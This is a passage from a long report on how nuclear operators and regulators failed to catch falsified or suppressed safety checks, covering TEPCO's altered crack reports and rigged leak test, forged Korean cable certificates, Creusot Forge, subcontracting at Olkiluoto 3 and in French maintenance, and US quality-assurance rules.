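Having Boeing staff and government inspectors alternate weeks was a sensible test, and a better basis for restoring the power than a promise from Boeing. But Boeing's staff knew that inspectors would do the same checks the following week, so the results are weaker evidence of how they will work without that comparison. The test also covered only whether finished jets were fit for delivery, a check MCAS would have passed because the fault was in the approved design.

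## Suppressed and forged nuclear inspections at Tokyo Electric and in South Korea

Some of Boeing's unit members had doubts about MCAS that never reached the regulator. In nuclear power, companies have gone further and altered the results of safety checks. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electricity company, hired inspectors who found cracks in its reactors, then told them to leave some out of their reports. In South Korea, a testing firm forged results for cables that were supposed to keep working during a reactor accident, and the operator installed the cables.

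### Six flaws in a steam dryer

In August 1989, reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, the plant where three reactors melted down in 2011, was out of service for a regular inspection. TEPCO had hired General Electric (GE) to examine the steam dryer, a metal structure that removes water from the steam before it reaches the turbines. Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector, worked for GE at the plant.

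GE's inspectors found six flaws, according to TEPCO's report on the dryer, *福島第一原子力発電所１号機－ドライヤ*. Three were in the drain channels. One of these had spread from the weld into the surrounding metal, and a piece might have broken off if the flaw had grown. The other three were thin cracks along a weld on the centre ring, the longest about 80 centimetres on a ring 14 metres in circumference. TEPCO decided it had to report only the damage to the drain channels. It did so on 8 September and gave that as the date of discovery, although GE had told TEPCO of the flaws about a month earlier.

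TEPCO's repairs then made the omission harder to correct. In October it repaired the centre ring by welding under water, which nobody had done in a Japanese reactor before. It planned to repair the drain channels the same way, until a welding expert advised that the government might want a test of the method first. A test would have taken too long, so TEPCO cut away part of the channels instead. Recording the earlier welding would now have revealed both the unreported cracks and a method TEPCO had decided not to submit for approval, so it kept no record of the repair.

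In July 1990, with the reactor running again, GE submitted a draft of its report in Japanese. TEPCO asked it to delete the three centre-ring cracks, move the inspection date close to 8 September and backdate the report by ten months to match the deadline in the contract. GE's subsidiary agreed. TEPCO later explained that contractors' drafts often needed correcting, and that its staff had come to see changing the facts as the same kind of correction. This is a believable explanation for the backdating but a poor one for deleting three cracks. Still, a client that is allowed to correct a contractor's draft can easily change the findings too.

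According to TEPCO's summary, Sugaoka also told the government that someone had turned the dryer the wrong way round, that the head of GE's team had told an inspector to sign a report omitting this, and that GE had deliberately left the cracks out of a video it made for the government. Reuters Events' *Tokyo Electric Power has a history of mismanagement and serious safety lapses* cites a CBS News report that Sugaoka himself was ordered to cut the footage.

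TEPCO could not confirm that the dryer had been the wrong way round. GE's English report contained wording that supported Sugaoka on this point, but TEPCO said none of its staff had seen that report until GE supplied it in February 2002. TEPCO also found no evidence that it had made such a video, which does not quite answer Sugaoka, who had said that GE made it.

### How the regulator handled the informant

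Sugaoka's letter reached the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, which then regulated nuclear safety, on 3 July 2000. The next day the ministry telephoned TEPCO to ask whether the allegations were true. According to TEPCO's history of the investigation, *調査開始から今日に至る経緯*, the company replied a day later and enclosed the inspection report from its archive. This was the version GE had altered at TEPCO's request, so it could not reveal the cracks that had been left out.

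At the ministry's suggestion, TEPCO also asked GE's subsidiary for its files, and the subsidiary replied that it no longer had them. Officials visited the plant in September and found nothing wrong after reading the same altered report and looking at scrap from the dryer, which TEPCO had replaced in 1991.

In August Sugaoka had asked the ministry not to reveal his identity. In November he wrote again with a second allegation, about a GE engineer and a lost wrench, and said officials could now identify him to the parties concerned. This chronology comes from *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002), a summary of the affair by the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, a government advisory body. On 25 December the ministry gave TEPCO documents he had signed and notes of his conversations with officials, which included his name. The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002) called this a leak that violated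 government policy.

Given the November letter, "leak" is too simple a word for the ministry's disclosure. But a review panel set up under the minister found it "extremely inappropriate" for officials to have given TEPCO private details about the informant, along with his name, which it did not necessarily need. The panel also criticised them for not contacting him directly at an early stage and for not using their legal power to demand a report from TEPCO sooner. These criticisms were fair. TEPCO could have checked the number of cracks without knowing who had counted them, and the ministry could have learned most of what TEPCO told it better from Sugaoka.

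Sugaoka may already have lost his job at GE by then. Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002), from an anti-nuclear campaign group, reported that his employer had laid him off for another reason. An inspector still working for a contractor would have been more exposed to retaliation, because TEPCO, as the contractor's customer, could have had him moved without punishing anyone itself.

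It was also unclear whether Japan's reporting system for nuclear workers, introduced after a fatal 1999 accident at a fuel plant, covered contractors' staff. In January 2001, a month after giving TEPCO the name, the regulator confirmed that it did. US law already protected contractors' employees who reported nuclear safety concerns.

Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, was more careful with a tip-off it received in February 2025 that Chubu Electric had manipulated earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant. Chubu had told the regulator that it collected 20 sets of data at random and chose from those close to the average. In fact it had asked a contractor to pick favourable sets from more than 1,000, according to Nuclear Engineering International. *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing* reported in January 2026 that the regulator spent months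 checking the facts with Chubu and held back an announcement, partly to protect the informant.

### The copies at GE

A new body, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), took over the case in January 2001. It relied on TEPCO to ask GE for information until October 2001, 15 months after Sugaoka's first letter, when it decided to question GE directly.

GE then found a copy of the 1989 dryer report in its files. In February 2002 it asked TEPCO for permission to give the report to NISA, because its contract required confidentiality. TEPCO first asked what the document was for and agreed about three weeks later. GE would not give the regulator evidence about TEPCO until TEPCO consented, although the delay was short in a two-year investigation.

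In March GE told NISA that other reports might also contain alterations, and by May it had identified 24 more suspect cases. According to Modern Power Systems' *GE's involvement*, GE suspended four employees and said it had learned late that one of its staff had gone to the regulator. On 29 August 2002 NISA and TEPCO announced 29 suspected cases dating from the late 1980s and the 1990s.

Many of the cases concerned the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel that guides the cooling water and helps keep the fuel aligned so that the control rods can enter. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* shows that the English reports for several reactors mentioned shroud cracks that the Japanese reports omitted. At reactor 2 of Fukushima Daiichi, TEPCO had the descriptions of cracks deleted from the English report as well, in case officials compared the two, and someone used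 a metal plate to hide cracks from government inspectors. At reactor 1, someone painted four clamps on a cracked emergency cooling pipe black to disguise them. In 1997 GE proposed mentioning signs of cracks in the shroud of a reactor at neighbouring Fukushima Daini, and TEPCO refused.

TEPCO concluded that it had acted improperly in 16 of the 29 suspected cases. NISA also ended up with 16, and thought six of them might have broken rules on technical standards or record-keeping. The 29 suspected cases involved 13 of TEPCO's 17 reactors, and the 16 confirmed ones involved 11. Counting cases can understate the number of falsified records, because one case could cover several years of reports on the same component.

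NISA said that the equipment still in use posed no immediate serious danger. Nuke Info Tokyo objected that the agency had based this on TEPCO's own calculations. TEPCO's history shows that the company had in turn relied heavily on analyses by GE. The conclusion may well have been correct, since many of the cracks were small and TEPCO had replaced some of the cracked parts. But NISA was trusting the judgement of two companies that had both helped alter inspection reports.

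### Resignations, shutdowns and new rules

TEPCO's chairman, president, head of nuclear power and two senior advisers resigned, according to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*. TEPCO disciplined 35 people in its nuclear business, and the ministry disciplined six of its own, including the head of NISA. The company also had to close reactors for new inspections. In 2003 all 17 were out of service, Deccan Herald reported. Hanaoka writes in *Social acceptance of nuclear power generation* that the shutdowns brought the electricity supply in TEPCO's area close to a crisis that summer.

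TEPCO said that its maintenance staff cared most about finishing inspections on schedule and restarting the reactors, and that they came to think they did not need to report faults that posed no danger. The rules encouraged this, because Japan, unlike many other countries, had no standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a reactor in service. Reporting a harmless crack could lead to an expensive repair and a public row.

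Parliament then changed the law to let operators keep a damaged reactor running if they first estimated how fast the damage would grow, and to punish them more heavily for hiding it, Modern Power Systems reported. The reforms also required operators to keep records of inspections that had been voluntary. Nuke Info Tokyo criticised the standard for acceptable damage as a reward for bad behaviour. The standard was still reasonable, because operators have less reason to hide small cracks if the law allows them. But it relies on operators to report their measurements of the cracks honestly, and TEPCO had just shown that it could not be trusted to do so.

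Other power companies had also kept quiet about cracks. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* reported that utility staff had concealed findings by GE, Hitachi and Toshiba. In October 2002, however, NISA found no false records at the other companies, although it thought they should have told the government about some of the cracks.

### A leak test with extra air

TEPCO's most serious offence came to light later that autumn. The containment vessel is an airtight shell around the reactor that should hold in radioactive gas after an accident. To test it, engineers fill it with pressurized air and measure how much escapes. At reactor 1 of Fukushima Daiichi, the leak rate was reportedly 2 percent a day, against a limit of 0.45 percent, but the instruments showed 0.12 percent during the official test, according to Modern Power Systems' *Tepco manipulated test results*.

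Workers produced the low readings by pumping in compressed air to replace what leaked out. TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team*, by five outside lawyers, confirmed that this happened in 1991 and 1992. The air came in through two of the plant's ordinary air systems. In 1992 a plate also blocked the pipe behind a leaking valve.

TEPCO and its contractor Hitachi at first disagreed over who had ordered this and who had injected the air, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* (2002). TEPCO's final report concluded that its own employees had made the decision and ordered Hitachi's workers to inject the air and seal the pipe. TEPCO had a strong reason to blame Hitachi, so its admission is fairly good evidence that its own employees gave the order.

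The government ordered reactor 1 to stay shut for a year. TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others. Hitachi's workers had helped to defeat a state safety test, but neither of the laws that TEPCO had broken applied to Hitachi, so the ministry could do little more than tell it to prevent a repetition. Hitachi cut the pay of its president and three others, and of one person at an affiliate.

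The lawyers found no fraud in later tests at reactor 1. For more than 200 tests at TEPCO's other reactors, though, they mainly reviewed TEPCO's own surveys, supplemented by findings from the plant manufacturer.

Government inspectors had been present for the rigged tests, and nobody needed to falsify the readings they saw. NISA responded by making unannounced checks from the preparation stage onwards and posting inspectors at key points around the plant. These measures would have given inspectors some chance of noticing an open air line or a blocked pipe, which they could not have detected from the readings.

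### What the Korean cables had to survive

In South Korea, the false results came from the testing firm. Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), the state-owned company that ran the country's 23 reactors, had bought control cables from the manufacturer JS Cable. These cables carry signals to safety equipment in an emergency. Each reactor used about 5 kilometres of them, according to The Korea Times (2013).

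The cables had to work in a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and fills the building with hot, radioactive steam. A cable can carry signals for years in a dry room and then fail when steam gets through its insulation. Laboratories therefore expose samples to heat, pressure and steam, and check that they still work, before the operator installs the cable. Without this test, an operator would find out that the cable was inadequate only during an accident.

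JS Cable used the Korean testing firm Saehan TEP, which passed part of the work to a Canadian laboratory. The regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, found that some of the graphs and test results were fabricated. Its chairman, Lee Un-chul, said that an employee of a Korean testing institute had forged a result and presented it as the work of an overseas institute. The regulator said the cables failed nine of 12 tests relevant to a loss-of-coolant accident, according to Bellona's *South Korea nuke plant operator honcho steps down* (2013).

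Engineers at the state-financed company that designs South Korea's nuclear plants were supposed to check the forged certificate that the testing firm, Saehan TEP, supplied for JS Cable's product. Prosecutors charged some of the design company's officials with taking bribes from Saehan TEP officials in return for accepting the substandard parts, according to The New York Times' *Scandal in South Korea Over Nuclear Revelations* (2013).

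The Supreme Court later upheld a ruling that the companies that supplied the defective parts for two reactors must pay KHNP 13.5 billion won. The Asia Business Daily's *Delay in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Due to Defective Parts* reports that JS Cable had colluded with domestic testing firms, including Saehan TEP, to falsify the reports.

### A tip-off and a search through the files

The authorities began to investigate in April 2013 after a tip-off, and announced the forgery on 28 May. They ordered two reactors, Shin Kori 2 and Shin Wolsong 1, shut down. The regulator would not allow these two, Shin Kori 1, which was already closed for maintenance, or the new Shin Wolsong 2 to run until KHNP had replaced the cables. The government considered rolling blackouts to get through the summer, according to World Nuclear News' *New component issues idle Korean reactors*.

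The regulator expected the work to take about four months, but the three reactors that had been in service did not get permission to restart until January 2014. Two more reactors, Shin Kori 3 and 4, were almost finished and contained the same cable. The cable failed new tests, and KHNP replaced it with cable from an American supplier. World Nuclear News' *Recabling delays Shin Kori start ups* put the delay at up to a year.

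The government then searched for other forgeries. By October 2013 it had checked about 22,000 test documents for parts at 20 reactors and found 277 forgeries (about 1.3 percent). It had also examined 218,000 documents for another eight units. By then prosecutors had indicted 100 people, including a former chief executive of KHNP and a vice-president of its parent company, Korea Electric Power, according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. These figures cover falsified safety documents in general, and most of the people indicted probably had nothing to do with the cables. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, the regulator's technical body, eventually counted 2,114 falsified test reports, according to WISE International (2017).

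Because only 1.3 percent of the documents were forged, the forgeries were hard to find by sampling. An auditor who picked 50 of the 22,000 documents at random would have had slightly more than an even chance of picking no forgeries at all. An auditor who did pick one might not have recognised it, because a forged report can have the right graphs, signatures and reference numbers. An auditor who works from a checklist, as ValuJet's did at SabreTech, may find only that the paperwork is complete.

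KHNP already had reason to distrust its suppliers' certificates. In 2012 it admitted that eight suppliers had faked certificates for thousands of parts over almost ten years, according to Power Magazine. Yet it took a tip-off to expose the cables the following year. If the allegations of bribery were true, KHNP could not rely on the design company's approval as a second check either.

Repeating the tests was a better remedy than reviewing the files. Testing a fresh sample of cable shows whether the cable works, even if the old report was forged. But testing is slow and costly, so no operator could do it for hundreds of thousands of documents. Operators can check the rest by asking the laboratory named on each certificate for its own copy. This would catch a supplier who had altered a genuine report, or a Korean firm that had invented a result from an overseas laboratory, but not a laboratory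 that had forged its own data.

### Creusot Forge

Test records were also forged in France, at Creusot Forge, a plant owned by the nuclear company Areva that made large steel parts for reactors. In 2014 tests revealed an anomaly in the steel of a new reactor vessel at Flamanville, and the French regulator, ASN, asked Areva to review the forge's work. In April 2016 Areva reported irregularities in the manufacturing checks on about 400 parts made since 1965, about 50 of which seemed to be in use in French reactors, according to ASN. The irregularities included altered or missing test results, as well as inconsistencies that may have been innocent. ASN's *Review of manufacturing files for components produced on the Le Creusot sites* (2017) counts 89 irregularities affecting working reactors run by EDF, the French electricity company, and describes how ASN extended the review to all the forge's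 files for EDF. Areva maintained that none of the irregularities posed a safety problem. Nuclear Engineering International reported that ASN had warned EDF in December 2005 about manufacturing irregularities at the forge. The wider falsification came out only after tests had found the anomaly in the Flamanville steel.

### Who paid and who saw the results

| Check | Who paid for it | Who saw the original results | What the regulator received |
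|---|---|---|---|
| TEPCO's steam dryer | TEPCO, the operator | GE and TEPCO | A report from which GE had deleted three cracks at TEPCO's request |
| TEPCO's leak tests | TEPCO, whose staff directed Hitachi's workers | TEPCO, Hitachi and government inspectors | Genuine readings from a rigged test |
| Korean safety cables | JS Cable, the manufacturer | Saehan TEP and, for part of the work, a Canadian laboratory | A forged report that the plant designer had approved |
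| Creusot Forge parts | Areva, which owned the forge | The forge | Production files with altered or missing results |

In each case, a company that wanted a favourable result paid for the checks, but the checks failed in different ways. GE's inspectors found the cracks and recorded them even though TEPCO was paying. TEPCO's influence came later, when it could edit the report and GE wanted to keep it as a customer. JS Cable needed a pass before it could sell its cable, and Saehan TEP forged one. Having KHNP hire the laboratory would have removed the manufacturer's direct influence over it, but KHNP was not neutral either, because it wanted its new reactors finished on time.

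Access to the original results probably mattered more at TEPCO. If GE had sent its reports to the regulator as well as TEPCO, officials could have spotted the deletions by comparing GE's version with TEPCO's. Instead they spent more than a year questioning TEPCO about a report that TEPCO had changed, and made progress only once they had GE's copies. An AI evaluator that is allowed to give its findings only to the developer is in much the same position as GE was in 1990.

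A copy of Saehan TEP's report on the Korean cables would have been useless because the firm had forged it. The regulator would have needed the Canadian laboratory's own data or a new test. Watching the leak test at Fukushima Daiichi was not enough either, because the inspectors were looking at the instruments while air came in through another part of the plant.

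## Long subcontracting chains at Olkiluoto 3 and in French reactor maintenance

During the construction of Olkiluoto 3, a reactor on the west coast of Finland, safety requirements had to pass through several companies to reach the people who mixed the concrete and welded the steel. Some of those people never learned what the requirements were or why they mattered. This happened without anyone forging a document, whereas TEPCO's contractors recognised the cracks they found and the company had to change their report to hide them.

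In December 2003, the Finnish power company Teollisuuden Voima (TVO), which already ran two reactors at Olkiluoto, hired a consortium of Siemens and Framatome ANP (later renamed Areva NP) to build a third. Under the turnkey contract, the consortium would design and build the whole plant and hand it over ready to run. The price was fixed at €3.2 billion, according to Yeo's *New nuclear* (Carbon Brief, 2015). TVO held the licence, so it was legally responsible for the safety of work that the consortium planned, priced and managed.

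The Olkiluoto 3 project needed about 2,000 subcontractors, whose workers spoke around 20 languages, according to Oedewald and Reiman's *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*. Both researchers had worked on an investigation of the project by STUK, Finland's nuclear safety regulator. Suppliers in the 1970s had needed fewer subcontractors because they did more of the design and manufacturing themselves. By the 2000s many of their experienced staff had retired, and Olkiluoto 3 was also the first reactor of its type, the EPR.

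### The concrete under the reactor

The reactor building stands on a slab of reinforced concrete three metres thick. Several organisations helped specify and test the concrete mixture before the pour in 2005, and STUK followed the preparations closely. The consortium had hired two Finnish companies, Forssan Betoni to supply concrete for the whole plant and Hartela to build the slab.

STUK published its investigation, report 1/06, in July 2006. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nuclear Lessons Learned* (2010) reproduces STUK's main conclusions about the slab. The invitations to tender for the concrete had stressed cost but had not mentioned the special quality requirements of a nuclear plant. The staff who made the concrete had received no training in nuclear practice, and nobody had explained to them how their work affected safety.

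During the pour, the pumps kept clogging and the concrete was at risk of drying out before the next load arrived, so the workers changed the mixture to keep it flowing. This might have been sensible on an ordinary building site, but here the approved mixture was part of the evidence that the slab would be strong and durable enough. Tests of that mixture were weaker evidence about a different one.

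*STUK's views on operating experiences from construction and commissioning phases of Olkiluoto* (Routamo, 2023) reports that TVO and STUK learned of the change only months later, when results from the finished concrete came in. TVO and Hartela also discovered that some test samples had disappeared. On 24 January 2006, Areva stopped the concrete mixing plant. It restarted the plant six days later and stopped it again on 6 February. The plant resumed work on 15 March, after TVO, Areva and STUK had inspected it. World Nuclear News' *New operation date for Olkiluoto 3* reported that STUK had ordered the halt, but the Royal Academy's more detailed chronology attributes it to Areva.

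The slab was good enough. Most samples reached the required strength after 91 days, and one area fell slightly short but would keep hardening. The concrete contained more water than planned, so it missed the requirement for resistance to aggressive chemicals. Engineers still judged its resistance very good in practice because the mixture contained a lot of blast furnace slag. TVO had an extra layer of concrete added to protect the slab against damp.

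Forssan Betoni's parent company said studies had found no deficiencies in the concrete it delivered, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva to produce Olkiluoto concrete*. The strength tests mostly support this, but the durability results do not. Areva later built its own mixing plant and took over production, which removed one company from the chain.

STUK was more worried about how the companies had behaved than about the slab. No manager on the site had authority over everyone working there. The consortium had split up the concrete contract, and nobody properly managed the boundaries between the parts. Earlier concreting had gone wrong, but this had not led to effective corrections in time. Once the problems with the slab emerged, the companies looked for someone to blame instead of changing how they worked.

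### A liner with holes in the wrong places

The steel liner is an airtight skin inside the reactor's concrete containment building. It is only 6 millimetres thick, so its safety depends heavily on the welds between its plates. Areva hired the German firm Babcock Noell Nuclear to design and supply the liner, and Babcock Noell subcontracted the manufacturing to Energomontaż-Północ Gdynia (EPG), an engineering works in Poland.

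EPG was therefore three contracts away from TVO, but Areva, TVO and STUK all audited it before production began. Areva and Babcock Noell kept quality controllers at the works, TVO checked quality every week, and STUK inspected finished sections before EPG coated them.

The specification allowed a gap of 2 to 5 millimetres between two plates before welding. Inspectors from TVO and STUK noticed wider gaps, and EPG had to delay production while it dealt with the problem. Wide gaps appeared again when EPG joined the plates into larger segments. STUK accepted those welds after extra tests, but it required EPG to remove and redo repairs that EPG had welded by an unapproved method.

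The most revealing mistake was that EPG made holes in the liner in the wrong places. Designers had changed the positions during the project, but EPG started work without receiving the new ones. Areva had authorised the work before the design documents were approved. TVO's inspectors found the misplaced holes, and the factory patched them and X-rayed the patches. Better training would not have prevented this error, since even a skilled and careful worker would have followed the drawing he had.

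The bottom section was also too wavy, which could have left pockets of air between the steel and the concrete and allowed the steel to corrode. EPG filled it with water to simulate the weight of the concrete, and the test suggested the load would flatten it. The designers still had grooves milled into the underside so that builders could inject concrete into any gaps.

### When everyone checks and nobody notices

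TVO and STUK caught the liner's faults because their own inspectors examined the steel at the works, but they learned about the concrete late because they were waiting for the companies in between to tell them. Routamo, who presented STUK's lessons from the project in 2023, credits the many layers of quality control with detecting and correcting deviations, a view that fits the liner but not other parts of the plant.

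Four of the five large forgings for the pressuriser, a vessel that keeps the cooling water under pressure, had to be remade. The manufacturer had not cooled them properly because a propeller meant to circulate the water in a cooling pond was not running. Nuclear Engineering International reported that TVO, Areva and STUK had all surveyed the factory without noticing.

In 2009 STUK found a welder on the site who had no welding instructions at hand, did not know the requirements and was using too much power. STUK asked TVO why supervision by the subcontractor, the supplier and TVO had not ensured that workers followed the instructions, according to World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto pipe welding 'deficient', says regulator*. Three layers of supervision protect less than they seem to if each supervisor assumes that another has checked the basics.

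### The lowest bid and a supplier new to Finland

STUK's investigators found that Areva had often chosen the lowest bidders, many of which had no experience of nuclear construction. They would have expected Areva to watch such firms closely, but it had not. By then the project had about 1,100 subcontracts, roughly half of them with Finnish companies.

The low prices probably came partly from the lack of experience. A firm that has never done nuclear work may not realise how much documentation, testing and waiting for approval it involves, and so leave those costs out of its bid. The tender for the concrete left out the requirements, which made this mistake more likely. The fixed price also gave Areva a reason to choose cheap subcontractors, although it later paid heavily for the delays.

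Like the small firms, the supplier at the top of the chain was inexperienced. In Finland, STUK reviews the design of important components before they are manufactured, and inspectors must approve the work at set points before it can continue. Laaksonen (2011), then STUK's director general, said that the supplier was not used to this. He also accepted that the Finnish requirements should have been explained more fully in discussions before the bidding, so TVO and STUK had not been clear enough with the supplier.

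The investigators also thought the chain of command from TVO through the supplier to the subcontractors was too long. Managers in the middle could not step in at once when quality slipped. STUK recommended putting one manager in charge of each unit of work who could give subcontractors binding orders. Air Midwest's layered contracts at Huntington had created a similar problem.

Seija Suksi, who led STUK's investigators, said STUK itself had no systematic way to analyse its findings and their root causes. The project's quality database soon recorded so many faults, large and small, that it was hard to tell which mattered. Oedewald and Reiman write that nobody was looking for trends in the database, so the companies dealt with problems one at a time.

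In 2008 a former employee of one of the companies on the site publicly criticised its safety culture and welding. STUK carried out several inspections and told TVO to monitor safety culture across the whole site systematically, even though the supplier managed the subcontractors. Its turnkey contract let TVO hand over project management, but TVO still had to know how people were doing the work.

Poor subcontracting explains only part of the project's history. The detailed design was unfinished when construction started, and getting approval for the control system took years. TVO and Areva blamed each other for the delays and took their dispute to arbitration. TVO had expected to start the reactor in 2009 but did not accept it from the consortium until April 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *TVO completes Final Takeover of Olkiluoto 3*.

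### Knowing the rule but not the reason

In 2007, a year after STUK's report, subcontractors welding the liner again used improper repair methods. Oedewald and Reiman then used interviews and documents to study how TVO and Areva passed safety requirements on to subcontractors. They found that the documents described materials, methods and tolerances in detail, but gave little explanation of what a component did or why its requirements were stricter than on other building sites.

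Some foremen could not say what might happen to the plant if their work fell short. They knew they had to report possible safety issues to their managers, but a foreman who does not know what a pipe is for cannot easily tell whether changing the order of the work affects safety. Some also struggled to persuade their workers to follow complicated procedures that the foremen themselves did not understand.

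Companies did explain more in meetings and training, but the explanations often did not reach the workers. In some firms only a senior manager attended the meetings. Some training took place once a month, and new workers arrived in between. Many subcontractors thought "safety" training was about avoiding accidents on the building site. Managers told the researchers that welders and fitters did not need to know much about nuclear safety as long as they followed instructions.

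When the instructions did not fit conditions on the site, workers relied on what they had learned in other industries. Oedewald and Reiman therefore argue that closer control is not enough and people throughout the chain need to understand the hazards. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *SafePhase* (2015), a study of large nuclear projects, also states that subcontractors should know the safety significance of their work, because this knowledge affects how they regard deviations.

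This is a good explanation of what happened to the concrete. A worker who knew that the approved mixture was part of the safety evidence would have had a reason to report the change that day. It is less convincing as a case against inspection. Oedewald and Reiman point out that hiring more quality controllers led to the detection of more faults, but extra controllers would be expected to find more faults even if the work was not getting worse. Their study also did not test whether workers who had been given reasons made fewer mistakes.

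They also argue that safety management should cover the whole network of companies, because no single company caused the problems at Olkiluoto. Vibeke Milch and Karin Laumann reached a related conclusion in *Interorganizational complexity and organizational accident risk* (2016), a review of research on accidents where several organisations share the work. They group the dangers into economic pressure, disorganisation, diluted competence and differences between organisations. At Olkiluoto these made one another worse. Price pressure brought in firms without nuclear experience, and those firms needed more guidance than a chain with nobody clearly in charge could give them. Research of this kind does not establish how many tiers are too many, but France has set a limit.

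### Contract workers in French reactors

EDF, which runs all of France's power reactors, shuts each one down every year or so to refuel and maintain it. By the usual estimate, contractors do about 80 percent of the maintenance during these shutdowns. They also receive about 80 percent of the collective radiation dose, which is the sum of the doses of everyone who works at the plants.

Since the two shares are about the same, they do not show that EDF gives contractors the most radioactive jobs. But doses vary widely between trades, which an average does not show. People who fit insulation, put up scaffolding or weld pipes near the reactor receive a far higher dose than someone who maintains a pump in the turbine hall. The law limits each worker's annual dose. A contract worker who gets close to the limit may lose access to the work he is paid for, so he has a reason not to want every exposure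 recorded.

Many of these workers travel from one shutdown to the next and live in caravans or rented rooms near the plant. When EDF puts a contract out to tender again, they may have to move to the winning firm or lose their jobs. The sociologist Annie Thébaud-Mony, who interviewed many of them, argued that subcontracting let EDF shift both radiation exposure and job insecurity onto them.

### The steam generator at Paluel

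On 31 March 2016 a used steam generator, about 22 metres long and weighing about 465 tonnes, fell inside the building of reactor 2 at Paluel, in Normandy. A steam generator uses hot water from the reactor to boil a separate supply of water for the turbines. A group of contractors that included Areva was replacing the reactor's steam generators and was lifting the old one when it fell. Nobody was seriously hurt, and the fuel was no longer in the reactor. The reactor had been shut since 2015 and did not restart until July 2018.

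EDF needed staff who could ask whether the lifting gear was suitable and what would happen if it failed, even if its contractors knew more about lifting a steam generator. Consultants working for the plant's health and safety committee later criticised how EDF had organised and supervised the contractors. The committee represented the workforce, which had an interest in that conclusion, but a fall of this kind was a serious failure of planning, whoever had designed the equipment.

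### EDF's own eyes and three tiers

When the steam generator fell, France already required operators of nuclear installations to monitor their outside contractors, under an order of 7 February 2012. For activities important to safety, the operator may not hire another firm to do this monitoring, as ValuJet did when it used consultants to watch a contractor. The operator may get technical help in some cases, but must keep the skills it needs to remain in control.

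A decree of 28 June 2016, three months after the accident, limited the contracting of work important to safety at plants in service to three tiers below the operator. The operator's contractor may hire a subcontractor, and that subcontractor may hire another, but the last may not subcontract the work further.

A French-style limit would have allowed Olkiluoto's subcontracting chain, because the Polish works that made the liner was on the third tier. The French limit applies to work on the site of a plant in service, not to making parts in a factory for a plant still under construction. Air Midwest's chain at Huntington had only two tiers.

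A limit on subcontracting tiers is still useful because warnings pass through fewer firms, a job can't be handed down so many times that its original terms are lost, and the operator can more easily keep track of who is in the building. But it does not guarantee that the firm at the bottom has received the right drawing. The 2012 order addresses that problem more directly, if EDF's supervisors understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong.

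### Should EDF do more of the work itself?

French unions have long argued that EDF should do more of its maintenance itself. In their view, EDF's supervisors lose the ability to judge a job once the company's own staff no longer do that work. They also say that contract workers hesitate to report faults, because a report can delay the reactor's restart and make their employer lose its next contract. Some unions would prefer better and more uniform employment terms for contract workers, whoever employs them.

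A parliamentary inquiry into nuclear safety and security, with Barbara Pompili as rapporteur, took up these complaints in 2018. It recommended that operators rely less on subcontracting and rebuild their own skills.

EDF replied with an argument similar to the airlines' case for contracting out. It said that shutdowns need large numbers of specialists for short periods, mostly outside the winter months, when France most needs its reactors. EDF also said that it remained responsible for the work and supervised it.

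EDF is right about the specialists, but supervising them takes experience that reading a contractor's file does not provide. EDF could keep enough of each important job in-house to train the people who will supervise the rest. The inquiry's recommendation did not bind EDF, and France still relies on supervising contractors and limiting tiers of subcontracting rather than requiring operators to do a set share of the work. The limit on tiers is now part of the Environment Code. ASNR, formed by merging the regulator ASN with the institute that gave it technical advice, has enforced the limit since January 2025.

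## The rules that make nuclear operators answer for their contractors

France sets a fixed limit on tiers of subcontracting. The US and the UK have no such limit and instead make the operator answer for everything it buys, however many firms helped to make it. The US rules concentrate on how the operator checks its suppliers. The UK regulator also looks closely at whether the operator's own staff know enough to judge a supplier's work.

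### What an operator may hand over

The main US rule is Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted the rule in 1970 after incidents and near-misses at increasingly complex plants, according to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*. Appendix B's 18 criteria cover the design, purchase, testing and documentation of equipment that a plant relies on for safety.

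Under Criterion I in the eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, an operator may delegate the work of setting up and running its quality assurance programme to contractors, agents or consultants, but "shall retain responsibility" for the programme.

The NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements* shows how licence reviewers can test whether a company is exercising this responsibility. The company must identify the major work it has delegated and describe how its managers supervise it. It must also give the supervisors' qualifications and explain how it decided on the number of supervisors. ValuJet had three representatives at SabreTech and would have struggled to justify that number.

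Criterion I also requires the people who check quality to have enough authority to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that somebody has carried them out. They must report to managers senior enough to protect them from pressure over cost and schedule. At Fermi 3, a reactor planned for Michigan, the quality programme gave inspectors the authority and responsibility to stop unsafe work, according to a presentation published by the NRC. Air Midwest's powerless site manager at Huntington would not have met this standard. But the checkers can still work for the company they check, as Boeing's unit members did, so they may still worry about their careers.

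Criterion VII covers purchases, including those made through subcontractors. The operator must evaluate suppliers before choosing them, obtain objective evidence of quality and, where appropriate, inspect the work at the factory and again on delivery. Documents showing the part's quality must be at the plant before anyone installs it. Criterion XVIII requires regular audits by trained people who have no direct responsibility for the area they audit. They must follow up on their findings and audit weak areas again if necessary.

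### One valve, from contract to defect notice

Suppose a company that makes valves for chemical works wants to sell one for a reactor's emergency cooling system. Unlike the FAA, which certifies repair stations, the NRC does not certify suppliers, so the reactor's operator must decide whether the valve maker is good enough. The contract requires the valve maker to run a quality programme that meets Appendix B, and the valve maker must pass the relevant requirements on to the foundry that casts its parts. The operator's auditors visit the factory and, if satisfied, add the valve maker to a list of approved suppliers.

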